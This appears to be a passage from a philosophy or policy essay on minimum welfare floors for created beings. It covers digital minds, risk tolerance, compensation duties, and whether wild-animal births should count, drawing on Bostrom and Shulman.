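A guarantee for listed beings doesn't discourage creation by itself, because a creator can't avoid the cost by making fewer beings from then on. But creators who expect later laws to protect the beings they make next will allow for the cost in advance. The greyhound law covers future pups as well as living dogs, so it made breeding more expensive in the last months of racing.

Digital minds would be easier to remove secretly. A company could delete its unhappiest copies the night before an inspection, and only a record of which copies had been running would reveal it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It could have full access to the company's computers, report any crimes, and discard its memory of everything else, so the company would keep its legitimate secrets.

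### How much risk to allow

So far the creator has been able to choose each being's lifetime welfare exactly. Suppose instead that each being has a 0.1% chance of falling below the floor, whatever the creator does. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 1,000 beings clear the floor is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 beings it is less than 0.01%. A rule that tolerated no risk would forbid creating even one being.

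Requiring a 95% chance that every being clears the floor would allow a creator to make at most 51 beings. A company that wanted 1,000 could split into twenty firms that each make fifty, with no change in the risk to anyone. Limiting the risk to each being is better because that limit doesn't depend on who owns which beings.

Copies of a digital mind may share a hidden flaw, so their risks may not be independent. If there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw puts all 1,000 copies below the floor, and otherwise none fall below it, the expected number of bad lives is one, the same as if each copy had an independent 0.1% risk. But a developer could reduce that number by running a few copies for a while before making the rest.

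One way to allow some risk is to set the floor on expected welfare, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A being with a 90% chance of a life at 10 and a 10% chance of a life at −40 has an expected welfare of 5, so it would meet a floor of 5. That seems far too permissive, because the one being in ten that lives at −40 gains nothing from the others' better lives.

A limit on the probability of falling below the floor would rule out that gamble, but it doesn't account for how far a being might fall. A 1% limit would forbid a 2% chance of a life at 4.9 but allow a 0.5% chance of a life at −1,000. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a much stricter limit for lives below zero than for lives between 0 and 5.

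Bostrom and Shulman's proposals allow some risk too. They oppose creating any mind that will probably have a wretched life, even one that would be glad to exist. They also want digital minds to spend nearly all their time above the zero point of welfare and no time far below it. The second proposal is stricter than a floor on lifetime welfare, which lets many good years offset a month of agony.

A rule could instead let creators take the risk but require them to bring any being that falls below the floor back up to it. If one being in a thousand needs extra care costing 1,000, the duty adds 1 to each being's expected cost, and the creator makes twenty-nine beings instead of thirty. The number falls only slightly because the creator pays only when something goes wrong, and insurance could spread the cost. But money can't help a being that has already died or has an untreatable condition. The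 most sensible rule would probably make creators compensate for harms that can be repaired and strictly limit the probability of any others.

### Births that a principal only permits

A farmer who breeds hens creates them deliberately. The owner of a wood merely permits thousands of animal births each spring that he could prevent, for example by draining the pond. If a welfare floor covers births that someone merely permits, it covers wild animals too.

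Many wild animals probably have short, bad lives. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs over their lives. If the number of frogs stays roughly constant, only about two of the offspring will survive to replace their parents, and the other 1,998 will starve, fall ill or be eaten. If tadpoles can suffer, nearly all of them may have welfare below zero. A strict floor of zero would then require the owner to stop the frogs from breeding. He couldn't comply by saving the tadpoles, because the pond would soon contain a thousand times as many frogs and too little food for them.

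An expected-welfare floor might permit the frogs to breed, depending on how bad an early death is. Suppose the two survivors each have a welfare of 10. If the other 1,998 each have a welfare of −0.1, the family's total is 20 − 199.8, so a tadpole's expected welfare is below zero. If the others are at −0.005 instead, the total is about 10 and the expected welfare is just above zero. Nobody can measure a tadpole's welfare that precisely, or be sure that it has any. A 1% limit on the chance of a life below zero would forbid the births in both cases.

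On the wide reading, a principal with power over a country's wildlife might therefore have to prevent most wild births. This would conflict with the guarantee for existing beings, because a heron alive today needs frogs to eat.

The wide reading would also apply to people. A government permits nearly every human birth in its territory, so it would have to prevent births to parents whose children were likely to fall below the floor. Enforcing that would require controlling people's bodies, which is a strong reason to reject the wide reading, even for someone who cares a great deal about children's welfare.

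There are other reasons to limit the rule to creators. The best explanation of a creator's special duty is its control over a dependent being, and the owner of a wood has much less control over a tadpole than a farmer has over a hen. Preventing most wild births would also be hard to reverse if the guess about tadpoles turned out wrong.

However, starving is just as bad for an animal that nobody bred. A narrow rule also invites evasion. A company could let its digital minds copy themselves and claim that it had only permitted the new ones, and a farmer who left a cockerel with the hens could make the same claim about the chicks. Permitting software to copy itself may be almost the same act as creating the copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the question of whether to limit which digital minds people permit themselves to create.

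The rule can cover these cases without covering tadpoles if it defines "creator" broadly. Bostrom and Shulman's definition includes the original developer, so a company would remain responsible for copies its minds made without instructions. The greyhound law covers every pup of a registered breeding female, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that anyone planned the litter. Similarly, a floor could cover any being born to animals someone keeps or running on computers someone controls.

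Some cases would still be difficult. A conservation group that releases frogs into a new pond intends them to breed, so it seems closer to a farmer than to the owner of an old wood. The more control an AI gains over an ecosystem, the weaker the excuse that it only let nature take its course.

Wild animals' welfare can still count if the floor doesn't cover them. Bostrom and Shulman think people should help nonhuman animals as well as digital minds. Principals could give wild animals' welfare some weight in an AI's objective, so that it would treat their diseases or reduce the number of starving young where it could do so safely. The AI could then weigh that aim against the herons' survival and the risk of being wrong about tadpoles, which an absolute floor would not let it do.
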